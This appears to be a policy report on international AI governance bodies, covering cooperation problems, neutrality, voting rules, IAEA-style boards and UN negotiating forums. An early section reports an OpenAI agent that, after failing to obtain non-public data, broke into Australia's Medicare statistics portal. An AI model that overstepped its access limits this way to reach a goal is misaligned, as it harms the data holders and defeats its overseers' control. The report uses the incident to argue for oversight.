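# International institutions for AI governance: negotiation, standard-setting and dispute resolution

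## Why states might want an international body for AI

International institutions for AI governance are bodies, existing or proposed, in which states and companies negotiate rules for artificial intelligence (AI), write shared standards, check compliance, and settle disputes. Some are intergovernmental organisations, which states create by treaty and give their own organs and staff. Others are private associations, and some are little more than regular meetings of heads of government. Many of the bodies now working on AI were founded for other purposes. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), for instance, dates from the age of the telegraph.

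Interest in international bodies for AI comes from a mismatch between the technology's global reach and the limited territory each state governs. A handful of companies, most of them American or Chinese, build frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. People in nearly every country use those models, which can now act on computers wherever there is an internet connection. Some national legislatures try to regulate beyond their own territory, but four problems remain that no state can solve alone.

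### Four problems of cooperation

Some harms from AI cross borders. On 19 June 2026, an AI agent (a model that carries out a task by itself, with tools such as a web browser) running inside OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from an Australian institute, it broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails that a minister tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August. On 10 September, twelve weeks after the breach, the team emailed an inbox that the responsible agency keeps for tip-offs from the public, and nobody noticed the message for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office heard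 about the breach nine days after the email was sent.

OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, so the damage was small, but the delay is more instructive. According to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*, OpenAI and its rival Anthropic later acknowledged to the Australian parliament that the decision to notify lay with them, and both said they would welcome a legal duty. The government has promised one, together with a regulator, in a bill due in 2027. That may well work for Australia, but it won't help the next country whose portal an agent opens unless that country legislates too and the company has enough business there to care. Economists call this kind of harm to outsiders a negative externality, and *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) bases much of its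 case for international governance on it. The paper argues that national regulation may fail even inside the state that passes it, because access to AI products and the effects of accidents both cross borders.

Competition is the second problem, because developers that are cautious can fall behind their rivals. Anthropic promised in September 2023 to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. It dropped the promise in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a "collective action problem", in which the developers with the weakest protections set the pace if one developer pauses while others carry on. The company now lists what the whole industry ought to do and declines to commit to it alone. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*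 repeats one executive's remark that unilateral commitments made no sense with competitors "blazing ahead".

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) takes its title from game theory's standard model of this trap. Suppose two labs must each choose whether to pause or continue. Both would rather see both pause than both race. But if the rival pauses, the lab that continues takes the lead, and if the rival continues, the lab that pauses falls behind while the rival's models still add to the danger. Continuing is the better choice either way, so both continue, and both get the outcome they like less. Promises alone don't solve this, since each lab has reason to break its own and to suspect the other's. In one set of commitments in its policy, Anthropic aims to stay in line with the stricter industry-wide measures where it can be confident that the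 other relevant developers are doing the same. An outside inspector could perhaps provide that confidence, which no lab can provide about its rivals.

A company that weakens a promise has a motive to blame its competitors, so this testimony deserves some scepticism. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund point out that the pause had always been conditional, because a footnote in the earlier policy let Anthropic lower its safeguards if others did not match them. They nonetheless judge the collective action problem to be real, and they worry that other companies, eleven of which had adopted similar frameworks, will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's chief adviser on AI, rejects the argument. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, in The Straits Times, reports that he told the labs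 they needed nobody's permission to slow down, and said their call for common rules smacked of "regulatory capture", in which established firms obtain rules that hobble newcomers. The suspicion about motives is reasonable, but a lab that stops on its own does not make other labs stop, and an international institution would be meant to address that part of the problem.

States face the same choice as the labs. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a joint slowdown, with common safety standards among democratic governments and negotiations with China. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed him. Trump refused because he wanted to keep the American lead over China. According to The Straits Times, the Chinese government also rejected a slowdown. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper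 Global Times, reported that Chinese experts believed both sides of the American debate wanted to contain China. Competitors tend to see each other's proposed rules as attempts to gain an advantage, whatever the rules' merits.

States might also want an international body because AI rules differ between jurisdictions. A developer that offers one model in the European Union, the United States and Australia faces three different sets of rules. The EU's AI Act applies to providers anywhere in the world if they place AI on the EU market, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules*. An amendment of July 2026 extended the Act's deadlines for systems it classes as high-risk and added new prohibitions. In the United States, an executive order of June 2026 lets companies decide whether the government reviews their new models. Australia has refused AI companies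 an exemption from copyright law and requires them to negotiate licences before they train on Australian material, according to TimesLIVE's *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026). Ho and colleagues warn that developers may be unwilling to export to countries whose rules are inconsistent or unsuitable, and that this could slow the development and deployment of AI.

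This is probably the weakest of the four arguments for a new body. Firms in many industries cope with differing rules, and some of the differences are deliberate. American officials denounced Australia's plans for online user safety as "censorship", and better drafting will not settle that kind of dispute. Technical AI standards are more promising, because experts from rival countries, including the United States and China, readily work together on them. Those countries' governments are much less willing to cooperate on ethical standards.

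Finally, many states feel the effects of models they neither build nor regulate. Australia has no frontier developer. It had no federal oversight of AI models either, according to Rebecca Johnson, a University of Sydney expert on evaluating AI, in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese's AI safeguards push*. The United States had no AI safety law to use, but in June 2026 the White House used export control law to ban two advanced Anthropic models for a couple of weeks, for fear that users could get round their cybersecurity guardrails. After the Medicare breach, the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, could voice "extreme concern" to OpenAI's chief executive. He also took the matter to the United Nations (UN), and his government joined more than 20 others in backing a call by the leaders of Finland and Norway for control of frontier models.

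Demand for an international body is strong among states with little control over AI, but in the autumn of 2026 the two governments with the most control over it were both refusing to slow down. Any design for such a body has to start from this situation.

### Kinds of body and kinds of rule

None of this proves that states need a new institution. Maas and Villalobos (2023), in *International AI Institutions*, a review of earlier proposals, treat institution-building as one approach among several. A state can regulate at home in ways that also affect foreign companies, as the EU does. States can hold that existing international law already covers AI, or they can widen the mandates of existing organisations. If they build a new institution, they can copy an existing model or design a new one. Maas and Villalobos also caution that states have recently preferred to extend existing norms and organisations,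 and that American policy has moved from treaties towards non-binding agreements.

The bodies themselves come in a few basic forms:

- A treaty organisation has states as members and a charter that fixes its powers. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which dates from 1957, promotes peaceful nuclear technology and watches for violations of the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons.
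- A private standards body publishes technical standards, which are documents of agreed requirements or methods, voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is the best known.
- An informal club is a group of states that meets and issues statements without a founding treaty. The G7 group of rich democracies is one.
- A scientific panel assesses evidence and leaves policy to governments, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) does.
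- A court or tribunal decides disputes according to law. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, a creation of the UN's sea convention, hears cases about that convention.

Existing bodies mix these forms. The IPCC's members are governments, and their representatives approve its key documents line by line, though any amendment must agree with the underlying scientific report. The World Trade Organization (WTO) hosts negotiations and also has a procedure for settling disputes.

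A second distinction is between binding law and soft law. Binding law between states consists mostly of treaties, which create legal duties among the states that ratify them. Soft law consists of declarations, principles and codes that states or companies endorse without being legally bound to follow them, such as the AI Principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). A body's form does not determine which kind it produces. The Codex Alimentarius Commission, for example, is an intergovernmental body, but nobody can enforce the food codes it publishes. Soft law can still be widely adopted. Many states that are not full members of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which writes standards against money laundering, adopt those standards because they see an interest in doing so.

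Supporters of soft law usually argue that governments can agree on it quickly and revise it easily, which matters because frontier AI models go out of date within a year. Maas and Villalobos record the complaint that broad forums take a long time to agree on the minimum every member will accept, and that the result has little force. Both descriptions can fit the same document. The prisoner's dilemma offers one way to judge when to use soft law. It may be enough when each party gains by following a common rule as long as the others do, as with a shared test method. But when each gains by quietly breaking the rule, a declaration does not change the incentive to cheat.

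### The call for an "IAEA for superintelligence"

Proposals for an AI treaty or agency go back at least to 2013, and in 2018 France and Canada planned an intergovernmental panel on AI like the IPCC. Heads of government took up the subject in 2023. On 22 May 2023, three of OpenAI's founders, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, published *Governance of superintelligence*, a short post about future systems far more capable than even human-level AI. It argued that the world would probably come to need "something like an IAEA" for efforts to build such systems.

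The founders proposed that any project above a certain threshold of capability, or of resources such as compute (the chips and computing time used to train and run a model), come under an international authority. The authority could inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers complied with safety standards, limit how widely a system was used, and set security requirements for it. The founders thought that tracking compute and energy use might make the idea workable. They suggested that companies first adopt parts of the regime voluntarily and that individual countries then put it into law. Elsewhere in the post, they raised the possibility of a collective limit on how fast frontier capability could grow each year, backed by a new organisation.

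OpenAI's founders wanted the agency to deal with existential risk and leave other matters, such as what an AI may say, to each country. Models below the threshold, including open-source ones, would not need licences or audits. The founders judged that the systems then on sale posed risks similar to those of other internet technologies. A sceptic could object that this exempted everything OpenAI was selling at the time. But the regime would have restricted the few companies likely to cross the threshold most, and OpenAI intended to be one of them.

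Three weeks later the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, told reporters that he would be "favourable to the idea" of an AI agency inspired by the IAEA. According to TRT World, he added that only member states could create such a body, not the UN Secretariat (the organisation's permanent staff). He instead announced an advisory board, which was within his power. The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, also supported the idea of an agency.

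### Two maps of the options

By late 2023 there were many proposals for international AI institutions, often with similar names. Two separate teams had each proposed an "International AI Organization". Two papers helped organise the ideas. Ho and colleagues, several of them employees of Google DeepMind, identified eight functions that might need to be carried out internationally, from safety research to control over inputs such as chips. They grouped these into four idealised institutions, whose roles new or existing bodies could fill. Maas and Villalobos instead sorted existing proposals for 49 AI institutions into seven models, along with 35 commonly cited examples from other fields and 24 that the literature had neglected.

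The two schemes overlap as follows.

| Function (the seven models of Maas and Villalobos) | Closest institution in Ho and colleagues | Example from another field |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific consensus-building | Commission on Frontier AI | IPCC (climate) |
| Political consensus-building and norm-setting | Advanced AI Governance Organization, in part | OECD, G7 |
| Coordination of policy and regulation | Advanced AI Governance Organization | International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) |
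| Enforcement of standards or restrictions | Advanced AI Governance Organization, possibly | IAEA (nuclear material) |
| Stabilisation and emergency response | None | Financial Stability Board (banking and finance) |
| International joint research | AI Safety Project | CERN (particle physics) |
| Distribution of benefits and access | Frontier AI Collaborative | Gavi (vaccines) |

In the scheme of Ho and colleagues, one organisation sets standards, helps states apply them and perhaps monitors compliance. Maas and Villalobos put enforcement in a separate category, which is practical because states willing to join a standards committee may refuse inspections. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that more intrusive monitoring makes consensus harder to reach.

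None of the four institutions covers emergency response, but in the Medicare case a state needed prompt notice of an incident that had begun in a company abroad. Nuclear law provides for such notice in the 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which Maas and Villalobos list among the promising precedents that AI proposals had overlooked.

Neither map has a separate heading for dispute settlement, which appears only within other models. One proposal in the review would let states and AI developers challenge an international alert about a dangerous system before an arbitration board, and another uses the law of the sea, including its court, as the template for an AI treaty. The lack of a separate heading is odd, because any rule that matters will produce disagreements about what it means and whether someone has broken it.

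Both papers are now best read as the source of the field's vocabulary. In 2023, Ho and colleagues found early efforts to set AI standards but little implementation support, oversight or certification. Governments have since set up AI bodies, and the capabilities that the papers discussed as future possibilities have partly arrived.

Four functions matter most to whether an institution can act as an intermediary between rivals: negotiating rules, writing standards, checking compliance and settling disputes. In each, one party can gain by controlling the procedure or the information. The rest of this report focuses on these four. Joint research and benefit sharing matter here mainly as inducements, since access to a common pool of advanced AI might persuade a state to accept rules it would otherwise refuse.

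## What makes an institution neutral

Two governments can sign a treaty, exchange the data it calls for and complain to each other when something goes wrong, all without an organisation. In *Why States Act through Formal International Organizations*, Abbott and Snidal (1998) explain why states still create and pay for formal bodies by pointing to two properties, centralisation and independence. A centralised body has a permanent structure and staff to manage its members' joint business, so each pair of members does not have to arrange everything afresh. An independent body can act with some autonomy in a defined area, so a government that would refuse a request from its rival may accept the same request from the organisation.

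Abbott and Snidal treat neutrality as independence plus impartiality. Independence is not enough, since an official who answers to nobody can still favour one side. But impartiality is hard to observe, so a more useful test is whether any party to a negotiation or dispute controls the institution's procedure, information or decisions. If none does, the institution is neutral, even though the parties may lobby, argue and vote freely. Neutrality also comes in degrees, and a body may be neutral between two small members but much less so between a small member and the body's largest funder.

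### Four jobs for a neutral body

Abbott and Snidal describe four roles that depend on neutrality, and each has a counterpart in AI. One is the information provider, which gathers facts that the parties would not trust each other to report. In the Medicare case, OpenAI itself assessed the damage its agent had done. An outside body could investigate such incidents, or confirm to one lab that another was keeping its promise to pause.

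Secrecy makes this job harder, because a lab that proves its safeguards to a rival may also teach the rival something. *Secrets in Global Governance*, by Carnegie and Carson, calls this kind of problem a disclosure dilemma and argues that international organisations can ease it. An organisation can receive sensitive material in confidence and publish only its conclusion. The other members cannot see the evidence, so they will accept the conclusion only if they trust the organisation's staff.

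A trustee holds something that neither side would leave with the other. The IAEA's founding statute lets members deposit nuclear material with the agency. The agency must spread its stores so that no country or region holds a large concentration, and a depositor cannot require the agency to keep its material separate. An AI body could hold secret test questions in the same way, since a developer that sees the questions in advance can train its model on them. Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, would be a more awkward deposit than uranium, because anyone with access can copy them and leave the original in place.

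An allocator divides a scarce resource among claimants who would otherwise keep arguing over it. *Should AI Be Organized?* (Jianyun Huang, Völkerrechtsblog, 2026) proposes a treaty organisation with a jointly administered pool of compute, and someone would have to decide which countries' researchers got computing time. The IAEA also has to allocate technical assistance, and its statute forbids it to attach political, economic or military conditions that conflict with the statute.

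Finally, an arbiter decides who is right. In AI governance, it might rule on whether a model had crossed the threshold for an outside audit, or whether a company had reported an incident in time. Governments may well accept a body in one of these roles and refuse it in the others. The IAEA, for instance, reports on suspected violations but cannot impose sanctions.

### Procedure, personnel and outcome

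A government that calls an institution biased may mean that the procedure gives one side an advantage, that the staff favor one side, or that the results always seem to help the same country, and each complaint has a different remedy.

An institution cannot be neutral in the sense of affecting every state equally, because any rule about AI changes the prospects of some states more than others. For example, a treaty that froze every state's compute at its present level would keep the leading state ahead for as long as the treaty lasted, even if every state had a vote, honest officials drafted the text, and the same rule applied to all. Having no rule also benefits some states more than others, usually the one in the lead. Members can still reasonably ask that nobody be able to dictate the result and that the institution apply the rule in the same way to strong and weak states.

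Neutral staffing is easier to achieve. Under the IAEA's statute, the Director General and staff may not seek or receive instructions from anyone outside the agency, and each member undertakes not to influence them. Recruitment must put competence and integrity first, with "due regard" for members' contributions and for geographical breadth. An AI agency could easily copy these clauses, but it would have trouble finding the people. Most people who know how frontier models work have worked for a few companies in two countries, and many own shares in them, but an agency that refuses to hire them will know less than the firms it deals with.

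### Seats on a board

Large organisations usually leave most decisions to a smaller board, so the board's composition matters more than the organisation's full membership. The IAEA's Board of Governors has 35 seats. Each year the outgoing Board designates the ten members "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy". If any of eight world regions has no member among the ten, the Board adds the most advanced member from that region. In practice, this fills 13 seats. The General Conference, in which every member state has one vote, elects the other 22 members for two-year terms, most of them under fixed regional quotas.

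Nuclear capability earns a state a place on the Board but no additional votes. If all 35 governors vote, an ordinary decision needs 18 votes, so the 22 elected members could pass it even if all 13 designated members opposed it. The budget needs two thirds, or 24 votes, so the 13 can block it if they vote together. They rarely vote as a bloc, since the most advanced nuclear states include rivals.

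*A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew, 2026) uses the agency's archives to trace the hard bargaining behind the formula, beginning with talks among twelve states in 1956. Belgium, then one of the main producers of nuclear raw material, claimed representation for producers "as a right", because without them there would be no agency. India's delegate warned that a Board dominated by a few industrial countries would create "a colonial situation" in the atomic age. Egypt wanted countries that claimed superiority in atomic energy to prove it. The first draft gave the Board 16 members, and the version the twelve eventually agreed on gave it 23.

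Egypt's demand would come up again with AI. A ranking of states could use compute, the test scores of their best models, or the number of researchers they employ, and each state would prefer the measure on which it did well. Even compute is hard to assign to a state when an American company owns a data centre in the Gulf. Someone also has to do the ranking, and the IAEA gives that job to its Board, on which the advanced states already sit.

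The Board can revise designations every year as technology spreads, which is at least one advantage over fixed quotas. The elected seats have been much harder to change. Members adopted an amendment to them in 1999 that had still not entered into force by 2026, according to Mayhew. The ranking of AI powers could change several times in 27 years, so the founders of an AI body would be wise not to write today's ranking into its treaty.

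*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compares five security agreements and finds a recurring compromise that gives capable states extra influence while guaranteeing places for different regions. The UN Security Council gives capable states even more influence. Nine of its 15 members must support a substantive decision, and any of the five permanent members can veto it. A member that is party to a dispute must abstain when the Council votes on recommendations for settling it peacefully, but can vote on sanctions or force. A permanent member can therefore block sanctions or force in its own disputes, and under a definition of neutrality based on control, the Council is not neutral in those cases.

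### One example under four voting rules

Much depends on the voting rule. Suppose state A holds 60% of the world's compute, state B holds 25%, and eight other states split the remaining 15% equally. The eight propose that international inspectors examine every very large training run. A and B, which carry out all such runs, vote against it. A and B then propose that any state wanting to build its first frontier model must get a licence from the states that already have one, and the eight vote against that.

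| Voting rule | Inspections (only the eight in favour) | Licences (only A and B in favour) | Whom the rule favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| One state, one vote; simple majority | Passes, 8 votes to 2 | Fails, 2 votes to 8 | The eight |
| Votes in proportion to compute; simple majority | Fails, with 15% | Passes, with 85% | A |
| Double majority: over half the states and over half the compute | Fails on compute | Fails on states | A, which can block alone, and any five states acting together |
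| Consensus | Fails | Fails | Whoever prefers to have no rule |

Equal voting lets the eight win votes, but winning may achieve little, because if A and B leave the organisation, the inspectors will have no large training runs left to inspect. Huang argues that equal votes would give states of the Global South leverage over the technologically advanced ones. That is true as long as the advanced states would lose something they want by leaving.

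Under weighted voting, A can pass any proposal alone, so B's 25% never changes the outcome. If the threshold were raised to two thirds, A would need the support of either B or four of the small states. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) weights votes mainly by economic size and requires 85% of the vote for its most important decisions. The United States holds a little over 16%, which is enough to block them.

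The double majority looks the fairest of the four because it stops both one-sided proposals. The EU's member governments use a version of it, with population in place of compute. In the example, though, A can still impose a rule on B with the support of any five of the eight, whereas B cannot impose one on A even with all eight. B gets a veto of its own only if the compute threshold rises above 75%, the combined share of A and the eight. The arrangement then resembles the Security Council with two permanent members. Two rival AI powers would probably insist on a similar arrangement before accepting binding decisions.

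Consensus protects each member from decisions it opposes, which is why governments like it for sensitive subjects, but it also lets the least willing member block change. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinates export controls on arms and dual-use technology, decides by consensus. Wasil and colleagues note accusations that Russia has used this rule to block updates to the control lists. When the technology changes every few months, a member that blocks updates can make a list useless.

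### Money, premises, leadership and the agenda

A government that loses the argument over votes can still seek influence through funding. An organisation that depends on voluntary contributions has to please its donors. Compulsory contributions on a fixed scale reduce donors' influence, although a large contributor can still refuse to pay. When the members of UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, voted to admit Palestine in 2011, the United States stopped funding the agency, which lost more than a fifth of its budget. CERN ties each member's contribution to national income, which at least keeps the scale out of the yearly bargaining.

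An AI agency would also depend on in-kind contributions. To test a frontier model, its staff need access to the model, computing time and often the developer's help, and only a few companies can supply these things. If a company can withdraw access, it has some control over what the agency can find out. Treaty rights of access and compute that the agency owns would matter at least as much as a secure budget.

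Where an organisation is based matters because the host country issues the visas. In 1988 the United States refused one to Yasser Arafat, the Palestinian leader, and the UN General Assembly moved its debate from New York to Geneva to hear him. The IAEA is based in Vienna, the capital of neutral Austria. For a body that stores model weights or incident reports, the host's laws on searches and data would matter more than its visa policy. An AI power's rivals will therefore scrutinise any offer it makes to host an institution, such as China's offer of Shanghai for the World AI Cooperation Organization that it proposed in 2025.

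An institution's convener can also raise doubts about its neutrality. Bayer's *Proposal for an International AI Governance Organisation to Prevent Catastrophic AI Outcomes* calls for the European Union to launch a new body, on the grounds that the EU has kept its "diplomatic neutrality" while the United States and China have lost trust. The EU may be neutral between those two countries, but it is hardly neutral between regulators and the companies they regulate, and American officials who already resent its digital laws would raise that objection.

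The choice of the head matters even more, because that person hires the staff and signs the reports. At the IAEA, the Board appoints the Director General for four years with the General Conference's approval. Wasil and colleagues add that a candidate needs two thirds of the Board, which prevents a narrow majority from installing a partisan. Removal matters as much as appointment, because a fixed term protects a director only if the members respect it. In 2002 the United States campaigned against José Bustani, head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), and a special session of members dismissed him by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. An international administrative tribunal later ruled the dismissal unlawful, but by then he had a successor.

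Control of the agenda attracts less notice than other influences on an institution's neutrality. The IAEA's General Conference represents every member and can formally discuss anything within the statute. But the smaller Board of Governors acts first on important matters. The Conference cannot admit a state that the Board has not recommended, and if it dislikes the Board's budget, it can only send it back.

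The order of votes can also decide an outcome. Suppose three equal blocs must choose between inspections, public disclosure of test results, and no rule. The first bloc prefers inspections, then disclosure, then no rule. The second would accept disclosure but opposes foreign inspectors, so it ranks disclosure first, no rule second and inspections last. The third wants no rule, but prefers confidential inspections to public disclosure. Two of the three blocs then prefer inspections to disclosure, two prefer disclosure to no rule, and two prefer no rule to inspections. If the blocs vote on two options first and then pit the winner against the third, the option introduced last wins. A chair who sets the order can therefore pick the result without breaking any rules, even though each bloc votes freely.

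### Companies at the table

Only states are members of the IAEA and the Security Council, but companies own much of the knowledge and equipment used in AI. The International Labour Organization (ILO) is the usual precedent for giving private parties a formal vote. Each member state sends four delegates to the ILO's annual conference: two from the government, one from employers and one from workers. Delegates vote individually, so an employers' delegate can vote against the government of the same country. Governments hold half the votes and a new labour convention needs two thirds, so governments cannot pass one without some support from employers' or workers' delegates.

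Huang suggests adapting this model into an advisory council where states, technology developers and affected communities would have an equal voice. Bayer goes further and would give states, companies, researchers and civil society equal representation in the organisation itself. Under that plan, states could veto basic standards but not technical enforcement. Companies would help regulate access to models but could not define risk categories on their own.

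Giving states and AI developers equal shares of the vote does not give each member equal weight. If 193 states share a quarter of the votes and five frontier developers share another quarter, each developer has nearly 39 times the voting weight of a state. The ILO avoids this because every country has employers and sends one employer delegate. Most countries have no frontier developer to send. A group of AI companies would be mostly American and Chinese, so the United States and China might in effect be represented twice, at least where a company's interests match those of its government.

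If the companies were shut out, delegates would write rules for systems they have never seen from the inside. Bayer's safeguards against capture by states or companies include rotating seats, open nominations, rights of appeal and public comment on important decisions. A simpler arrangement would let companies give evidence and comment on drafts but keep them out of votes on their own compliance. This follows from the definition of neutrality, which rules out control by a party but allows it to contribute expertise.

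### Power and the institution

This attention to seats and votes may seem naive to realists, who explain international politics by the distribution of power among states. *The False Promise of International Institutions* (Mearsheimer, 1994) argues that no authority stands above states and no state can be sure of another's intentions. Each state therefore cares about its position relative to the others, and may reject a deal that benefits both sides if its rival gains more. It also fears that the rival will cheat. The strongest states create and shape institutions to keep or increase their share of power, and the rules last as long as the balance of power behind them. On this view, NATO helped to keep the peace in Europe during the Cold War because it was a tool of American power. In *The Iron Cage of International Anarchy* (2026), Mearsheimer still calls great power competition endemic.

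His argument implies that the voting rule hardly matters for the ten states. A will ignore any result it dislikes, and the other nine know this when they draft the proposal. The IAEA's designated seats fit the theory rather well, since the nuclear powers wrote rules that put themselves on the Board. The American and Chinese refusals to slow down in 2026 also fit it.

Keohane and Martin (1995), in *The Promise of Institutionalist Theory*, accept much of this. They too treat states as self-interested, and they do not expect institutions to work where states have nothing to gain from cooperation. But they reply that institutions make a difference "in conjunction with power realities". A state that knows little about its rival has to plan for the worst, which is expensive and sometimes dangerous. If an institution provides reliable information, the state can plan for what is likely. That information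 can also show whether gains are evenly divided over time, so a state that worries about relative gains has more use for an institution. Where several possible agreements would leave everyone better off, an institution can also help states settle on one.

They also ask why governments spend so much money and reputation on bodies that supposedly have no effect. Mearsheimer predicted in 1990 that NATO might fall apart and the European Community weaken once the Soviet threat was gone, but by 1995 both were expanding. Ruggie (1995), also replying to Mearsheimer, points out that American leaders after the Second World War pursued institutional aims alongside the balance of power. A realist can answer that American power kept NATO alive after 1990, as it had before. NATO's history alone can't settle the question, because power and institutions changed together.

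The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Mearsheimer allows that rivals make deals when the terms roughly reflect their power and address the fear of cheating, as in the arms control agreements of the Cold War. Keohane and Martin concede that institutions make no difference between two states whose interests conflict completely. They cite work by Snidal suggesting that worries about relative gains matter much less when more than two states are involved or when the common gains are large. Frontier AI is close to the hard case, since two states are far ahead of the rest. But their interests do not conflict completely, because neither wants AI agents breaking into its hospitals or terrorists using a model to make weapons. A neutral body has the best prospects on such subjects and rather poor prospects on the question of who leads.

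A different objection concerns the staff. Barnett and Finnemore (1999), in *The Politics, Power, and Pathologies of International Organizations*, observe that scholars had explained why states create organisations but had paid little attention to what the organisations did afterwards. In their account, a bureaucracy draws authority from its rules and expertise, and uses it in ways its founders never intended. Much of this power lies in classification. The officials of an AI agency would decide in practice what counts as a frontier model or a reportable incident. They might widen either category because they believed in the danger, or because doing so would justify a larger budget.

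Mearsheimer objects that institutions have too little independence from states, while Barnett and Finnemore object that their staff may have too much. Guarding against one problem tends to worsen the other. The IAEA's statute is meant to limit both risks by placing the Director General under the Board's collective control and forbidding individual members to give the staff instructions. An AI agency would need similar lines of authority, and its Board would need its own technical advisers to tell when the staff had interpreted a definition too broadly.

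## Where governments negotiate on AI, and how talks become obligations

An AI agency's staff can interpret a definition broadly only after governments have agreed on one, and by December 2026 governments had agreed on very little. They were discussing AI in at least seven forums, ranging from a UN conference open to every state to a private channel between the US and China. None of these talks had yet created a new legal duty for an AI developer.

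### From shared facts to legal duties

The treaties on the ozone layer show how talks usually become law. Scientists first gathered evidence that chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans could destroy ozone. In 1985 governments adopted the Vienna Convention, a framework convention, meaning a treaty that sets general duties and a procedure for adding detailed protocols later. It required cooperation on research but set no limits on chemicals. The Montreal Protocol, adopted two years later, listed specific substances and set dates for cutting them.

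After establishing the facts, governments often adopt a declaration before they negotiate a treaty. A declaration is soft law, so governments give up little by signing it, and it gives later negotiators agreed wording to start from. On many subjects, governments never move from a declaration to a treaty.

A treaty binds a state once the state has ratified it under its own constitutional procedure and enough other states have ratified it for it to enter into force. A minister's earlier signature mostly signals intent, although the state should then avoid defeating the treaty's purpose. In the United States, ratifying a formal treaty requires the approval of two thirds of the Senate. The Clinton administration signed the Kyoto Protocol on climate change in 1998, but the country never ratified it.

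Negotiators also decide how many ratifications a treaty needs to take effect. The Montreal Protocol needed eleven, from parties that together accounted for two thirds of world consumption of the chemicals it controls. The 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests is still not in force because all 44 states on a list must ratify it, and several have refused. An AI treaty with a low threshold could take effect without the main AI powers, while a high threshold could allow any one of them to delay it.

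Even then, a treaty of this kind binds states and not companies. If governments agreed that developers must report serious incidents, each would still have to pass a law requiring its own companies to do so.

The table shows how far each forum had got by early December 2026.

| Forum | Furthest step reached | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue | Shared facts and discussion | Voted against the Panel's members | Supports a leading UN role |
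| Bridgetown summit (UN and Barbados) | Political appeal | No known commitment | No known commitment |
| Paris Call (states and companies) | Declaration | Has not signed | Has not signed |
| Council of Europe convention on AI | Framework convention, not in force | Signed, has not ratified | Has not signed |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Founding treaty, ratification under way | Outside | Founder and host, has ratified |
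| US-China dialogue and incident channel | Political agreement between two governments | Party | Party |
| Autonomous weapons talks | Mandate to draft an instrument | Resists binding rules | Open to a new protocol |

### The UN track

AI reached the UN in 2013, when a UN human rights investigator asked whether weapons that choose their own targets could comply with the laws of war. Renata Dwan, a senior fellow at the UN Foundation, told the podcast host Mark Leon Goldberg that as the discussion spread, Western governments and campaigners saw AI mainly as a human rights issue, while many developing countries wanted to talk about access and economic growth. Dwan was on the team negotiating the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 UN agreement, and found that some of those countries suspected talk of "safety" was a way to keep the technology from them. They feared a repeat of the nuclear non-proliferation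 treaty, which lets five states keep nuclear weapons and forbids them to the rest. She now sees more agreement that AI's risks need managing.

In resolution 79/325 (2025), the UN General Assembly set up two bodies, one of which is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its 40 members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer. They review existing research and write a yearly summary that should be relevant to policy without prescribing it. Their mandate does not cover military AI.

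The Secretary-General proposes the Panel's members and the Assembly appoints them. In February 2026 the Assembly appointed them by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. The American delegate called the Panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. The vote showed that a majority can create a fact-finding body over the objection of the leading AI power. But the Panel has no right to test a model or question a developer, so it depends on what laboratories publish and on experiments by outsiders.

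The second body, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, is a yearly conference of governments, companies, researchers and campaigners. It first met in Geneva in July 2026 and will meet in New York in 2027. Its co-chairs summarise the discussion, but delegates do not negotiate a treaty. Its main achievement so far is probably broad attendance. UN Secretary-General Guterres said 111 of the participating countries had never before joined a discussion of AI governance, according to UA.News' *Guterres calls for global AI safety rules*. That is more than half of the UN's members, and few of them would have been included in the smaller clubs.

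In September 2026, according to A News, the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, called on companies to accept independent audits and mandatory testing before they deploy a model. They called on governments to write common standards and set up joint reporting of serious incidents. Under their proposal, UN members would also work towards an institution that could set standards, help with verification and bring states together when AI systems reached certain levels of capability.

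Støre compared the institution to the IAEA, as OpenAI's founders had in 2023, but his plan is vaguer than theirs. Crossing a threshold would at least bring governments into talks, but the appeal leaves open what they could do there. That vagueness probably made it easier for more than 20 governments to support the appeal. The IAEA's statute took effect about three and a half years after President Eisenhower proposed the agency in a December 1953 speech, and both nuclear superpowers helped write the statute.

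Guterres proposed a faster timetable on 23 November 2026, when he asked states at an AI safety summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, to develop a "globally inclusive and principles-based multilateral framework for AI risk management" within a year. He wants independent oversight to back the framework, according to Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*. He also wants it to cover common safety measures, coordinated testing, basic transparency and independent evaluation of frontier models.

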